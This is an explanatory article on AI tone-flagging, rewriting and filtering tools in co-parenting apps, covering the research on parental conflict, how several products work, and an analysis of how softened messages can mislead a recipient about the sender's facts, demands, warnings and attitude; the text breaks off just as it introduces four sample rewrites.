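# AI Tone Rewriting in Co-Parenting Apps and Its Cost in Honesty

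## Why do co-parenting apps check the tone of messages?

A co-parenting app is a phone or web application that separated parents use to exchange messages, schedules and expenses concerning their children, usually with a permanent record of everything they send. Several of these apps now include software that checks messages for hostile wording. Depending on the app, it may warn the sender about a draft, suggest a calmer version, or soften a message before it reaches the other parent. The apps do this because conflict between separated parents is associated with distress in their children, and much of that conflict takes place in writing. It is less clear whether a softened message still gives an honest picture of the person who sent it.

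### What the apps contain and how parents come to use them

*Co-parenting Apps*, a legal-information page from the University of East Anglia in England, lists the features these apps usually have. They include a shared calendar with a way to request changes, a place for health and school information, photo sharing, audio and video calls, a form for requesting money, and a tone-checker. Neither parent can alter a message once it is sent, and either can print the record for a court. The app confirms when the other parent first saw a message, and it may use GPS to show that a parent reached a handover on time. Grandparents or social workers can sometimes have accounts too. The page puts the cost at around £100 a year for each parent, but prices vary a lot. Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a guide for parents choosing an app, gives annual prices from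 nothing to A$491 each.

Some parents choose an app themselves, some use one because a lawyer or mediator suggests it, and some use one because a judge has ordered it. For *Family Law Professionals' Views of Post-Separation Parenting Apps*, Payne, Smyth and colleagues (2022) surveyed 344 mediators, lawyers, judges, psychologists and others who work with separating families in Australia and New Zealand. About nine in ten had met clients who used an app or wanted to, 76% had recommended one, and 55% had heard of the apps through a court order that named one.

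The survey also asked professionals why their clients wanted an app. The most common answers were to reduce conflict (85%), to limit dealings with the other parent (80%) and to improve communication (76%). Only 40% mentioned documents for legal proceedings, which is surprising given how prominently app companies advertise record-keeping. These are the professionals' impressions, and the parents might have answered differently. Still, they fit Payne and colleagues' explanation of why such apps appeal to parents in high conflict. Parents who message each other can't see or hear each other and don't have to answer at once, so their exchanges are less emotional to begin with, and a tone-checker removes some of the emotion that remains.

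### Hostile messages and children

Most separated parents manage tolerably well. Hoppe, Kotecha and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary evaluation of the BeH20 co-parenting program*, cite estimates that ongoing high conflict affects 5% to 10% of separating families. They estimate that this amounts to between 200,000 and 400,000 families in the United States, which has over four million domestic relations cases a year.

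The best-supported finding about children in these families is that they tend to have more internalising problems (anxiety, low mood, withdrawal) and externalising problems (aggression, rule-breaking) when their parents are in more conflict. *A meta-analysis on interparental conflict, parenting, and child adjustment in divorced families* (2020), by a team at Utrecht University, pooled results from a systematic search for studies published before October 2019, covering 115 samples and 24,854 divorced families. The correlations were mostly statistically significant but small.

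The Utrecht team also studied how conflict between parents affects a child, and found that it does so partly by worsening parenting. Van Dijk, van der Valk and colleagues (2021) published corrected figures in *Corrigendum to “A meta-analysis on interparental conflict, parenting, and child adjustment”* after finding a calculation error. In these figures, a parent's hostility towards the child had a standardised coefficient of 0.235 with internalising problems and 0.241 with externalising problems, so one standard deviation more hostility went with roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more problems. The indirect effect of conflict between the parents on the child's problems, through hostility towards the child, was 0.038 for internalising problems and 0.039 for externalising ones. An effect of this size is detectable across thousands of families but slight in any one of them, so even software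 that removed every insult from every message would leave most of the differences between children unchanged.

*Conflict between divorced parents can lead to mental health problems in children* (D'Ardenne, 2021) describes an Arizona State University study of 559 children aged 9 to 18. The researchers asked whether the parents fought in front of the child, spoke badly of each other, or used the child to carry messages. Exposure to conflict predicted a fear of abandonment three months later, and that fear predicted mental health problems ten months later, as reported by the children and their teachers.

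Angry messages between parents may distress a child who never reads them. In *Parental Conflicts and Posttraumatic Stress of Children in High-Conflict Divorce Families*, Lange, Visser and colleagues (2021) followed 107 children from 68 Dutch families with no current violence between the parents. Judges or child protection services had referred all of the families because the fighting threatened the children's wellbeing. The researchers included written contact when they measured how often the parents were in contact, because clinical experience suggested that even the sound of an incoming text may distress a child if a parent's anger always follows it. The share of children with a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder was 46% at the start of a four-month group programme and 34% at the end. The study had no control group, so the programme may not have caused the drop. The children's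 distress could also be a cause of the conflict rather than a result, since a parent who sees a child in distress may blame the other parent and fight harder.

In the Dutch data, parents who reported more conflict tended to have less contact, and the amount of contact made no detectable difference to the link between conflict and the children's symptoms. These findings don't support having such parents write to each other less. Changing how they write looks more promising. Hoppe and colleagues review studies in which calm, respectful disagreement went with fewer problems in children, and they conclude that how parents argue may matter more than how often.

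The research offers little more support than this for checking tone, and it leaves a gap because none of these studies scored the wording of messages. The Dutch questionnaire, for example, asked parents whether they fought with their former partner over the child's wellbeing, and asked children how often their parents fought in front of them. Parents who exchanged polite messages about a custody dispute could still score high on the first question.

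### What people advised before there was software

Lawyers, mediators and therapists were telling separated parents to watch their tone long before apps checked it. They usually advise parents to write as they would to a colleague and to keep to the child and the practical matter at hand. Bill Eddy, an American lawyer and mediator, developed a well-known version of this advice called BIFF, which stands for Brief, Informative, Friendly and Firm.

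Suppose one parent sends a message accusing the other of forgetting their son's inhaler again, calls them useless, and demands to know whether his dentist appointment is on Thursday. A businesslike BIFF reply might ignore the insult and deal only with the inhaler and the appointment: "Thanks for telling me about the inhaler. I'll drop off the spare by six tonight. The dentist is Thursday at 3.30 and I'll take him."

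"Grey Rock" goes further. The name comes from self-help writing about manipulative people, and the idea is to be as dull as a stone, so that someone who enjoys provoking a reaction gets none. The same reply in Grey Rock would be: "Inhaler by six. Dentist Thursday 3.30." A long run of such messages can look cold or obstructive to an outsider, who in a custody case may be a judge. "Yellow Rock", a warmer variant, tries to avoid this by keeping the emotional distance but adding politeness: "Hi Dan, thanks for letting me know. I'll bring the spare inhaler by six. The dentist is Thursday at 3.30. Hope you both have a nice evening."

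The writer of any of these replies may be furious, and Dan could not tell. Human advisers were recommending softening (any change that makes a message less hostile, whoever makes it) well before AI was involved. A parent who follows their advice softens the message personally and knows exactly what was removed.

Answering calmly is also hard for someone who has just been called useless. BeH20, the course that Hoppe and colleagues evaluated, uses sixteen weeks of coaching and group sessions to teach parents to answer calmly and settle disputes in a businesslike way. Parents who finished it reported a large improvement in the relationship, but they rated both "before" and "after" in one sitting, once the course was over. In a second, more careful study, eleven parents kept daily diaries, and their animosity fell during the course. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If coaching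 is slow and parents have little help at the moment of writing, it is easy to see why a prompt inside the message box looked like a good idea.

### What the professionals hoped for and what worried them

In the written answers to a survey of 344 professionals, researchers found three broad benefits: accountability, convenience and containment. Accountability comes from the record, since parents who know that a lawyer may read their messages have a reason to behave. Convenience comes from having the calendar, receipts and school letters in one place. Language checks fit most naturally under containment, which means keeping contact within limits, for example by confining it to one channel so that parents don't have to share a phone number, or by capping how many messages can arrive in a day.

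The respondents also saw risks in the same functions. An expense tracker lets a parent claim back the cost of school shoes, but an abusive parent can use it to intimidate the other by listing needless expenses. A former partner can see where someone was from a location log meant to prove a punctual handover. Of the professionals, 33% had clients who feared that a former partner might use an app to control them or put them in danger. The figure was 58% among barristers, though there were only nineteen of them, and 20% among mediators. Only 11% of respondents had ever discouraged a client from using an app.

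These figures are uncomfortable because the people giving the advice knew so little about the apps. They rated their own knowledge at an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and only 35% of those who had recommended an app had tried it first. Payne and colleagues suggest several explanations, including faith in technical fixes, word of mouth, and the wish to do something when parents refuse to talk at all. The sample was not random and probably over-represents people interested in apps, so the profession as a whole may well know even less.

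Mediators' enthusiasm fell somewhat once they tried the apps. In a later part of the same project, thirty divorce mediators worked in pairs to test nine apps by acting out high-conflict exchanges. On average they rated most of the apps between "poor" and "fair", although they rated messaging higher than the calendars and expense trackers. According to the Australian National University guide, many of the mediators had expected every app to stop users from sending abusive messages or too many messages, but only some apps did, and the quality varied. Tone checking therefore responds to a demand that professionals already had. The guide also reports that no data exist on whether co-parenting apps work.

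### AI between the sender and the reader

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf to achieve a communicative or personal goal. The definition covers an email program that proposes replies, but not a chatbot that doesn't write on anyone's behalf. Hancock and colleagues classify these systems by, among other things, how much the AI changes, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver.

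These distinctions matter for co-parenting apps, which use AI in three ways:

- A tone flag is a warning, normally visible only to the sender, that a draft may read as hostile or upsetting.
- A rewrite suggestion is an AI-written version of a draft that the sender may accept, edit or ignore.
- An incoming filter softens or shortens a message for the recipient after the sender has sent it.

If the app flags a message, the sender writes any new words. If it rewrites the message, the AI supplies the words, but the sender sees and approves them. A filter screens messages for the recipient, and the sender may never learn what the other parent read.

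Hancock and colleagues note that in text, readers learn about each other mainly from what a message says and how it says it. An app might turn the earlier inhaler message into "Please remember his inhaler. Is the dentist on Thursday?" The evening would probably go better for everyone, including the boy. But the parent who receives it wouldn't know that the other is enraged or thinks them useless, and might have wanted to know that before agreeing to swap weekends or opening the front door on Friday. The honesty cost of softening is what it leads a reader to believe falsely, or fail to learn, about what the sender said, meant or felt, even when the calmer message is good for the family.

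## How do the tools flag, rewrite and filter messages?

Most of the AI in co-parenting apps either flags a draft or suggests a rewrite before the parent sends it. BestInterest, a newer app for parents in high-conflict separations, also filters messages on arrival. The companies explain how to use these features but disclose little about how the AI processes messages. More detail is available about a 2023 research prototype, although it was built for small legal disputes and not for parents.

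### LLMediator, a published design

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an experimental chat platform where two people try to settle a dispute, for instance over a debt or a broken camera, by messaging each other. When one of them writes something inflammatory, the platform sends the draft to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and shows the sender a calmer version.

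The platform first has to recognise an inflammatory message, and Westermann and colleagues considered several ways of doing this. A large language model could judge every message, but that would cost money and delay sending. A smaller model could score messages for anger or negativity, a keyword search could look for swear words, or the sender could ask for help. LLMediator uses the keyword search and a button for asking, because the researchers mainly wanted to see how well GPT-4 would rewrite messages. A keyword search is crude, since it would flag a friendly message with a swear word in it and miss "I see you've put yourself first again." The researchers also point out that someone has to decide how angry a message must be before the software steps in, which they call a policy decision.

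For the rewriting, GPT-4 was told to keep the content of the message but "make it less confrontational and more encouraging for an amicable settlement". These instructions can conflict, because sometimes the content is itself confrontational. In one example, the sender complains about a water leak and finishes with "Fix it or I will see you in court!" GPT-4 turned this into a hope that the two could find a solution "before considering legal action". The rewrite still mentions legal action, but as a remote possibility rather than an ultimatum.

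Their other two examples changed more. A sender who was owed $1,000 called the borrower "the worst friend ever" and ended the friendship, but GPT-4's version proposed that they discuss the matter "as friends". Another sender wrote that they had told a neighbour about the neighbour's overhanging tree on 3 April ("I told you"), but in the rewrite the sender only "noticed" the tree that day. Whether the neighbour had known could matter a great deal if the two later argued about who was to blame.

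Westermann and colleagues judged that GPT-4 appeared to keep the important elements of the messages, and it did keep the sum of money, the dates and the leak. Current models are much more capable and would probably not make the mistake about the tree. But GPT-4 was following its instructions when it added the offer of friendship, so a better model given the same instructions might make the same offer, only more gracefully.

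LLMediator shows the rewritten message to the sender, who can send it, edit it first, or send the original. The researchers decided against sending the rewrite straight to the other side because an inaccurate one might cause a misunderstanding and senders might resent losing control of their own words. They also doubted that it was fair to put words in someone's mouth. Co-parenting apps that rewrite drafts give senders much the same choice. Westermann and colleagues tested their system only on made-up disputes, so they could not report how real senders used that choice.

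### OurFamilyWizard

OurFamilyWizard, an American app dating from 2001, has a tone flag called ToneMeter that predates the current generation of AI. WIRED's *Divorced?*, an October 2025 article about AI for separated parents, reports that the company used to market ToneMeter as "emotional spellcheck". The software ran a basic sentiment analysis on each draft and labelled wording as "concerning", "aggressive", "upsetting" or "demeaning".

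If Dan, the father who was angry about the inhaler, had typed his message into this version, a small scale of one to four bars would have turned red, perhaps with the label "aggressive". He would have had to find better words himself. OurFamilyWizard's help page *Messages* shows a sample in which ToneMeter applies that label to "Why are you so bad at being on time?" The sentence contains no rude words, so the software must do more than search for them.

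Dan could also have ignored the bars and pressed Send. ToneMeter has never blocked abusive messages, and the Australian National University guide to these apps warns that it may give false hope to parents who expect it to. It also did nothing about incoming messages. The other parent could not see its flags, and they did not appear in the exported record. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter for Messaging* advertises the same check for journal entries, although the Australian guide says the tool works only in messages.

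In 2025 OurFamilyWizard added rewriting to its ToneMeter and called the result ToneMeter AI. According to *ToneMeter AI*, a company page from the trial period, the software highlighted a passage and labelled it "Negative", with no further explanation. The parent could click to see a suggested rewrite, click again to replace the draft with it, and still edit or discard it before sending. The old ToneMeter had given some description of the problem but no suggested rewrite. A parent in a hurry would probably prefer the new version, but might learn less from it about how their own writing comes across. The company says parents pick up better habits from seeing calm versions of what they wrote.

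OurFamilyWizard announced at the launch that the tool had helped rewrite over 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents in a six-month trial, and that 90% of trial users had found the suggestions helpful. That is about four rewritten messages per parent. One parent told the company that they used it for every message, so some parents must have used it far more than the average, and many others can hardly have used it at all.

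The present version keeps the name ToneMeter for the flags and calls the rewriting tool Writing Assistant. OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?* takes a parent through it:

1. The parent types a message, and ToneMeter highlights sentences and phrases in red without being asked.
2. The parent taps the Writing Assistant button to see a rewritten version.
3. The parent can choose a considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional tone, ask for another attempt, or switch back to look at the original.
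4. The parent applies the suggestion to the draft, makes any further changes, and presses Send.

Depending on the tone chosen, a rewrite can add or remove feelings as well as change how polite a message is. With "neutral", Dan might get "Please remember his inhaler. Is the dentist on Thursday?" With "considerate", he might get "I know the mornings are a rush, but could you pack his inhaler? And is the dentist still on Thursday?" Both versions are invented examples. The second expresses sympathy for the other parent's mornings that Dan doesn't feel.

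OurFamilyWizard promises on its current product page, *Tonemeter & Writing Assistant*, that the tool doesn't change a parent's meaning or delete important details. On the help page, the company advises parents to review every suggestion carefully, make sure the final message reflects what they want to communicate, and remember that they are responsible for what they send. This is good advice, but parents wouldn't need it if the promise always held. It also leaves the checking to a parent who may have been too upset to write the message unaided.

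The promise also depends on what counts as meaning. The company advertises that the tools produce neutral messages "no matter how you felt when you wrote the original version", so it can't be counting the sender's feelings as part of the meaning. By that standard, a rewrite that keeps the inhaler and the dentist has kept Dan's meaning, and his contempt for the other parent is not an important detail, though the other parent might disagree.

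OurFamilyWizard keeps no log of who used Writing Assistant or when, and only the final version of a sent message goes into the record. Its *How do I use Tone Analysis?* adds that drafts "aren't saved or shared with your co-parent until you tap send". It is unclear what "saved" covers here. The Australian guide describes users storing drafts in the app, so some drafts must exist on a device or a server before they are sent. A draft also has to reach the company's own servers for its AI to rewrite it. The safest reading is that an unsent draft stays out of the record and the other parent can't see it.

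### TalkingParents and AppClose

TalkingParents, another American app, includes two tools in its most expensive plan. Sentiment Scanner rates a message as positive, neutral or negative. According to the company's launch statement, parents also get a short explanation of any wording that may seem blaming, defensive or hostile. The second tool, Writing Assist, rewrites messages.

The scanner works only when a parent taps it. TalkingParents' *How to use Sentiment Scanner?* explains that parents can scan their own drafts and sent messages, but never the other parent's messages. Requiring a tap is a weakness, because a parent who is angry enough to need a warning may not stop to ask for one. Scanning a sent message comes too late to change it, although a parent looking back over a bad month might learn from the ratings.

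According to TalkingParents' *How to use Writing Assist?*, parents using the tool choose between the terse Grey Rock style and the politer Yellow Rock. They can switch between their original message and the suggested rewrite, edit either, and send whichever they prefer.

TalkingParents suggests scanning a message, rewriting it, and then scanning it again to see whether the rating has improved. A better rating would show only that the tone had changed, so the parent has to check separately that the pick-up time is still correct. Neither parent can see the other's ratings, and what the company calls its Unalterable Records do not show whether a parent used these tools.

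AppClose introduced its version, Co-Parent Assist, on 29 May 2026, according to its launch announcement (AppClose, 2026). It differs from the others mainly in when it checks messages. *How do I use Co-Parent Assist while messaging* says parents can turn on an automatic check separately for each chat. If Dan turned it on, the app would hold his message for a moment after he tapped Send while the AI checked it, then show him a warning screen listing possible problems. He could send the message anyway, close the screen and edit it, or ask for a "safer version", which the AI can't always produce. With the automatic check off, he would have to press a separate button to have the message checked.

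A warning that appears as a parent sends a message is harder to overlook than coloured bars beside the text. It might also be more irritating, particularly if the parent meant what they wrote.

Co-Parent Assist may also read recent messages in the same chat. This should help it judge tone, which depends on what came before. "Fine, do what you like" could be a generous answer to a request to swap weekends or the end of a bitter argument. Reading the chat also means that the AI may process the other parent's messages to help Dan with his.

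AppClose is unusually open about what its *Co-Parent Assist* feature stores. Only the sent message becomes part of a parent's records, but the company may keep the draft, the suggestion and related scores to run the feature. It may also score sent messages for qualities such as toxicity. If a parent deletes an insult from a draft after a warning, the company may therefore still have a copy.

### Relate's bot and general chatbots

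A parent can get a message rewritten without using a co-parenting app. Relate, a relationship charity covering England and Wales, offers a standalone tool called the Sounding-board bot. The parent enters a draft, such as a WhatsApp message about childcare, and gets suggestions for making it clearer and less aggressive. The parent then decides what to copy into WhatsApp. Relate doesn't deliver the message or keep a record of it.

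The charity Relate's press release *New AI tools facilitate clearer communication for couples and co-parents* (2023) briefly describes how staff built the bots by gathering training material from various sources, checking it for clinical accuracy, and adjusting the result over several months. The release is dated Tuesday 23 July 2023, but 23 July fell on a Tuesday in 2024, so the bots may be a year newer than the date suggests. Coram's *AI tools to support co-parent communication* (2025) lists the Sounding-board bot with two others, one that gives co-parenting advice and the In-the-Middle bot, which offers a child's view of a situation such as a change of schedule. The UK Department for Work and Pensions funded all three. Neither document covers what Relate does with the drafts parents enter.

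Other parents use ChatGPT or Google Gemini. Jill Seiferth, a family lawyer in the Washington area, said in Washingtonian's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce* (December 2025) that many people now run messages through ChatGPT before sending them to a former partner, and that this has made the messages less emotional and more productive. Lawyers used to do some of this work. Sean Schmergel, another lawyer in the article, has helped clients draft emails at a lawyer's hourly rate, which costs much more than even the most expensive app.

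With a general chatbot, the parent writes the instructions. Dan could ask for a calmer message that keeps all the facts, one that will impress a judge, or one that makes the other parent feel guilty without using any rude words. Co-parenting apps limit this choice to a few tones or methods that the company has picked. The chatbot's only information about the family also comes from Dan, whose account of the argument is unlikely to be neutral.

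Using a chatbot can also leave a record. The lawyer Cheryl New described a custody case in which the other side had printed out both the ChatGPT messages and the requests that produced them. New obtained the printouts through discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other. OurFamilyWizard keeps no log that Writing Assistant was used, so a parent who switches from a chatbot to the app may leave less evidence of what they first wrote. Drafting with AI is now common enough that TalkingParents has published *How to Benefit When Your Co-Parent Uses AI to Communicate*, by Andrews, for parents who notice that the other parent's messages have suddenly become calm.

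### BestInterest and other incoming filters

The tools described so far depend on the hostile person wanting to stop. Sol Kennedy, a technology entrepreneur, separated from his wife in 2020. According to WIRED, he paid extra for ToneMeter, but it could only check the messages he wrote, and his ex-wife's messages were the ones that spoiled his days. For a time he had an assistant read them first. When that became too expensive, he built BestInterest to do it with AI.

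Kennedy told VanValkenburg and Gore, in *Interview with Sol Kennedy, Founder of the Best Interest Parenting App*, that a parent who downloads the app gets a new phone number to give to the other parent. The other parent texts that number as usual and need not know that an app is involved. In its App Store listing, BestInterest calls this arrangement Solo Mode. A filter, which the listing calls Message Shield, intercepts each incoming text, removes whatever the recipient doesn't need to act as a parent, and delivers the rest. The recipient sees a note that there is more to the message and can open the original later, perhaps when the children are at school or during a session with a therapist.

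In Kennedy's example, the other parent calls the recipient a jerk and adds, "pick them up at eight, or else". The recipient sees "please pick them up at eight". The AI has removed the insult and the threat and added "please". Kennedy gave a similar example, about a drop-off at nine, on another podcast, Breaking Free from Narcissistic Abuse.

The recipient agrees to these changes in advance by turning on the filter, and nobody approves them one by one. The recipient can catch a bad rewrite only by reading the original, but installed the app to avoid doing that. If the AI drops something important from a very unpleasant message, the mistake could go unnoticed for some time. The note that there is more to read helps, but a recipient who sees it on every hostile message may start to ignore it.

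The app can also control when a parent is notified about messages. An older version of the BestInterest listing offers daily or weekly notifications about messages from the other parent, and the current version mentions a fix for a fault that had silenced alerts for some users. A weekly summary may relieve a parent who dreads getting a text, but it would come too late if the school had just sent the child home ill. The listing describes no exception for emergencies, so a parent who chooses weekly notifications would need to find out how an urgent message would get through.

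BestInterest also checks outgoing messages, with a tool called Tone Guardian. At one point in the interview, Kennedy says that the app only reviews the user's message and gives feedback, but he later says that it will stop an emotional message before it goes out. In its App Store listing, the company promises that Tone Guardian will make all of a user's messages calm and "court-ready". That promise is too strong if users can still send the original. If they can't, BestInterest gives them less control over their own words than the other apps do.

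If both parents join, they can message each other inside the app and both get the coaching. A user can also let a lawyer, therapist or mediator view the message log. Kennedy has said the original texts remain available, and the filter would be far more worrying if they didn't.

Some apps filter incoming messages without AI rewriting. Peaceful CoParenting Messenger, one of the apps in the Australian guide, lets a paying user replace swear words with asterisks, cut incoming messages to 150 characters, limit how many arrive in a day, or allow only a set of ready-made phrases about arrangements for the children. These controls are crude but predictable, and the asterisks show where a word is missing. Divvito, a free Australian app, can turn explicit language into emoticons. The exported record then contains the emoticons instead of the words, so a parent could not use it to show a judge what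 the other parent had called them.

### Does the other parent learn about an ignored warning?

OurFamilyWizard, TalkingParents and AppClose show the recipient the sent message but none of the AI's feedback on the draft. A parent who receives an insult might want to know whether the app warned the sender first, because an insult sent after a warning is harder to excuse as a slip.

When a parent opted in to the trial of ToneMeter AI, OurFamilyWizard sent the other parent a general notice that the tool might be in use from then on. The notice did not refer to individual messages. The current help pages do not mention such a notice.

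The clearest exception is coParenter, an app that MEL Magazine examined in an undated article from some years ago. When a user started typing a swear word, the app asked whether they really wanted to send a hostile-sounding message. Co-founder Eric Weiss said that if they sent it anyway, the system flagged the phrase and might make it available to a judge, lawyer or mediator. He reasoned that people behave better when others can see them. Even here, the flag was for professionals, and Weiss did not mention showing it to the other parent.

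Divvito lets recipients list words or phrases they want flagged. If the sender uses one, the app tells the sender that it is on the recipient's list. This could prompt a parent to reconsider the message, but it could also show a hostile parent which words hurt the recipient.

### What the companies don't disclose

OurFamilyWizard describes its AI as a set of fine-tuned large language models, which are general models it has trained further for its own purpose. It runs them on its own servers and doesn't send messages to outside AI companies. AppClose also hosts its own model. Neither product page names the underlying model, so outsiders can't look up how it performs on other tasks. TalkingParents' *Privacy Policy* (March 2026) allows the company to use AI to analyse message content but names neither a model nor an AI supplier.

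BestInterest is the exception. In *Show HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, Kennedy, writing as solfox, listed the parts he had used, including Google's Gemini, some functions from OpenAI, and Twilio, a service for sending and receiving texts. A large AI company may therefore process the words of a parent who texts a Solo Mode number without the parent knowing that AI is involved.

There is even less information about training data. OurFamilyWizard's *Tonemeter*, a 2025 product page, mentions feedback from real people who helped train the model, but not which messages they reviewed. Kennedy told VanValkenburg and Gore that BestInterest's training drew on exchanges from people who had tested the app, with help from Ramani Durvasula, an adviser who makes videos about recovering from abuse. Each exchange also involved another parent, and Kennedy did not say whether those parents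 had agreed to the use of their messages. In the Hacker News post, he wrote that a leading competitor, which he did not name there, had acknowledged to WIRED that it trained on users' personal correspondence.

None of these companies' product or help pages gives an error rate. ToneMeter could flag a harmless message or miss a cruel one, and either mistake would be annoying but visible to the sender. A rewrite that moves a pick-up from Thursday to Friday, or weakens a warning about a child's allergy, could do more damage because it would still read well. OurFamilyWizard's 90% figure doesn't measure such errors, since parents can call a suggestion helpful without noticing what it left out. If about a hundred of the 10,000 trial rewrites had lost an important detail, the satisfaction figure could have been the same.

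A company's staff could write several hundred angry drafts containing known times, requests and warnings, run them through the tool, and count how many of those details remain. This would measure how much information the tool preserves without anyone having to read users' private messages. The company could also publish its threshold for flagging a message and how often the tool flags messages that human readers consider harmless.

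### The tools side by side

| Tool | What triggers the AI | What it changes | Who approves the change | Who can see the original | What remains stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ToneMeter | Writing a draft | Nothing; it labels the wording | The sender makes any change | The sender | The sent message; no flags in exports |
| ToneMeter with Writing Assistant | Writing a draft (flags); tapping a button (rewrite) | Wording, in one of five tones | The sender | The sender | The sent message; no log of AI use |
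| TalkingParents | Tapping a button | Wording, in Grey Rock or Yellow Rock style | The sender | The sender | The sent message; no note of AI use; storage of drafts not stated |
| AppClose Co-Parent Assist | Tapping Send, or a separate check button | Wording, if the sender asks for a "safer version" | The sender | The sender; the company may keep a copy | The sent message; possibly the draft, suggestion and scores, outside the records |
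| Relate's Sounding-board bot | Entering a draft | Suggested wording | The sender | The sender | Not stated |
| General chatbots | Entering a draft and a request | Whatever the sender asks for | The sender | The sender; sometimes a lawyer, through discovery | Depends on the service; also any printouts |
| BestInterest, incoming | Arrival of a message | Removes hostile content and rewords the rest | The recipient, once, by turning on the filter | The sender, and the recipient on request | The original, alongside the filtered version |
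| BestInterest, outgoing | Sending a message | Suggests calmer wording | The sender, though it is unclear whether they can refuse | The sender | Storage of drafts not stated |
| LLMediator (prototype) | A listed word, or tapping a button | Wording, to encourage a settlement | The sender | The sender | Not stated |

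## When does a softened message misrepresent its sender?

AppClose advertises that Co-Parent Assist softens a parent's wording while keeping the "original intent intact", and OurFamilyWizard makes a similar promise about meaning. To check either promise, one must first decide what the original message conveyed. An angry text may contain a fact, a demand, a warning and an expression of contempt, and a rewrite can keep some of these and lose the rest.

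### Five parts of a message

Suppose that Dan, the father in the inhaler example, was due to collect his son at five on Friday but came at 5.40, his third late arrival in a month. That evening Ruth, the boy's mother, types: "You were 40 minutes late again. He was in tears by the time you got here. You don't care about him. If it happens once more I'm calling my lawyer." This draft is invented, as are the rewrites of it below. It conveys five things:

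- Facts: Dan was 40 minutes late, he had been late before, and the boy cried.
- Requests and refusals: Ruth wants Dan to be on time, although she never asks him outright. In another message this part might be a refusal, such as "No, you can't have him at Easter."
- Warnings and commitments: Ruth will call a lawyer if it happens again.
- The sender's attitude: Ruth is angry, and on Friday evening she thinks Dan doesn't care about his son.
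- Who chose the words: Ruth did, without help.

When Ruth writes "You don't care about him," Dan can reliably learn only her opinion of him, because she can't know what Dan feels. The sentence should therefore be counted as part of her attitude, even though it is phrased as a statement of fact.

Philosophers of language would say that Ruth's requests and warnings depend on the force of her words as well as their content. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with "You'll be more punctual in the future," a sentence Ruth might have written. It could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and someone can understand every word without knowing which. If an AI turns Ruth's threat into a hope, it may keep all the content about punctuality but change the force, and Dan would then be wrong about what she intends to do.

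Readers treat a message's wording as evidence about its writer. One parent complained in an App Store review of TalkingParents that the other parent's girlfriend also wrote from his account: "I never know who I'm talking to." AI help seems to weaken this evidence too. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people see messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

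### Lying, misleading and withholding

According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted definition is that someone lies when they make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. If Ruth misread the clock and Dan was only ten minutes late, she was wrong but didn't lie. If an AI changed 40 minutes to 14 in Ruth's message and she didn't notice, Dan would receive a false statement, but nobody would have lied to him.

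Misleading means causing someone to believe something false, and a true statement can do it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for doing this on purpose, but use "mislead" for accidents too. "Mislead" therefore fits most AI rewriting better, since nobody may have wanted the reader to get the wrong idea.

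Withholding, or leaving something out, can't be a lie on the usual definition, because a lie requires a statement. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be deception. Some say that hiding part of a newspaper from a person so that they never learn of an earthquake deceives them. Others reply that the person is uninformed rather than mistaken. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted on the web page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, says that deliberate withholding becomes deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion, a test that suits edited messages well.

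These distinctions are easy to apply to the facts in Ruth's message. She would be lying if she knowingly sent the wrong number of minutes. "You were late on Friday" would be true, but it could mislead a stranger into thinking it was the only time. If she left out the crying, Dan might just never hear about it.

Ruth can mislead Dan about how much a request matters to her, even though a request isn't a statement and so can't be a lie on the usual definition. "It would be lovely if you could aim for five" suggests that 5.40 is tolerable. A softened refusal can mislead too, since a parent who reads "I'd rather not swap weekends" may think there is room to negotiate when the answer was no.

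With warnings and commitments, the usual fault is insincerity. The *Speech Acts* entry describes someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch with no intention of going. The promise is real but defective. Ruth's warning would be similarly defective if she had no lawyer and no plan to find one. A rewrite that removes a sincere warning creates the opposite problem, because Dan doesn't learn of something she will do.

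It is harder to judge whether a message misrepresents its sender's attitude, because so much politeness is conventional. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if both understand this to mean that she doesn't want to see him. "Hope you both have a nice evening" can work the same way between separated parents. But the encyclopedia also describes a husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good when he thinks it is ugly. This is a small lie, because he wants her to believe it. Whether a kind phrase misrepresents Ruth therefore depends largely on whether Dan would take it as a formality or as a sign of what she thinks.

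A parent who doesn't mention the AI is withholding information about who chose the words. The omission becomes misleading if Dan takes Ruth's new calm as proof that she has forgiven him. Ruth is lying if he asks whether she wrote the message herself and she says she wrote every word.

Many people feel that misleading is less bad than lying, so a parent might be comfortable sending a message that misleads without saying anything false. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argued that misleading is no better. As Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reconstructs the argument, any moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The liar and the careful misleader have the same motive and cause the same false belief, so only the method differs, and Saul thinks this matters no more than the choice between a knife and a gun. Barber objects that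 method sometimes does matter. For example, asking a neighbour for a bicycle is better than taking it in the night, even if the neighbour hardly uses it.

Barber still agrees with Saul that the line between stating a falsehood and insinuating one isn't the important one. Barber focuses instead on dishonesty, defined as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether or not one states it. One example is a job applicant who remarks of a rival, "I never realised Mr H was fired for selling commercially sensitive information," when nothing of the kind happened. Barber argues that this is wrong because it abuses the practice of communicating by language, which everyone depends on. Separated parents depend on it heavily, since each may have no other way of learning what happened to their child that week. By Barber's definition, a rewrite could be dishonest even if every fact it states is true.

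### Four softer versions of Ruth's message

An AI could soften Ruth's draft in many ways. The four versions here all drop "You don't care about him" because any tone-checker would probably start with that line.

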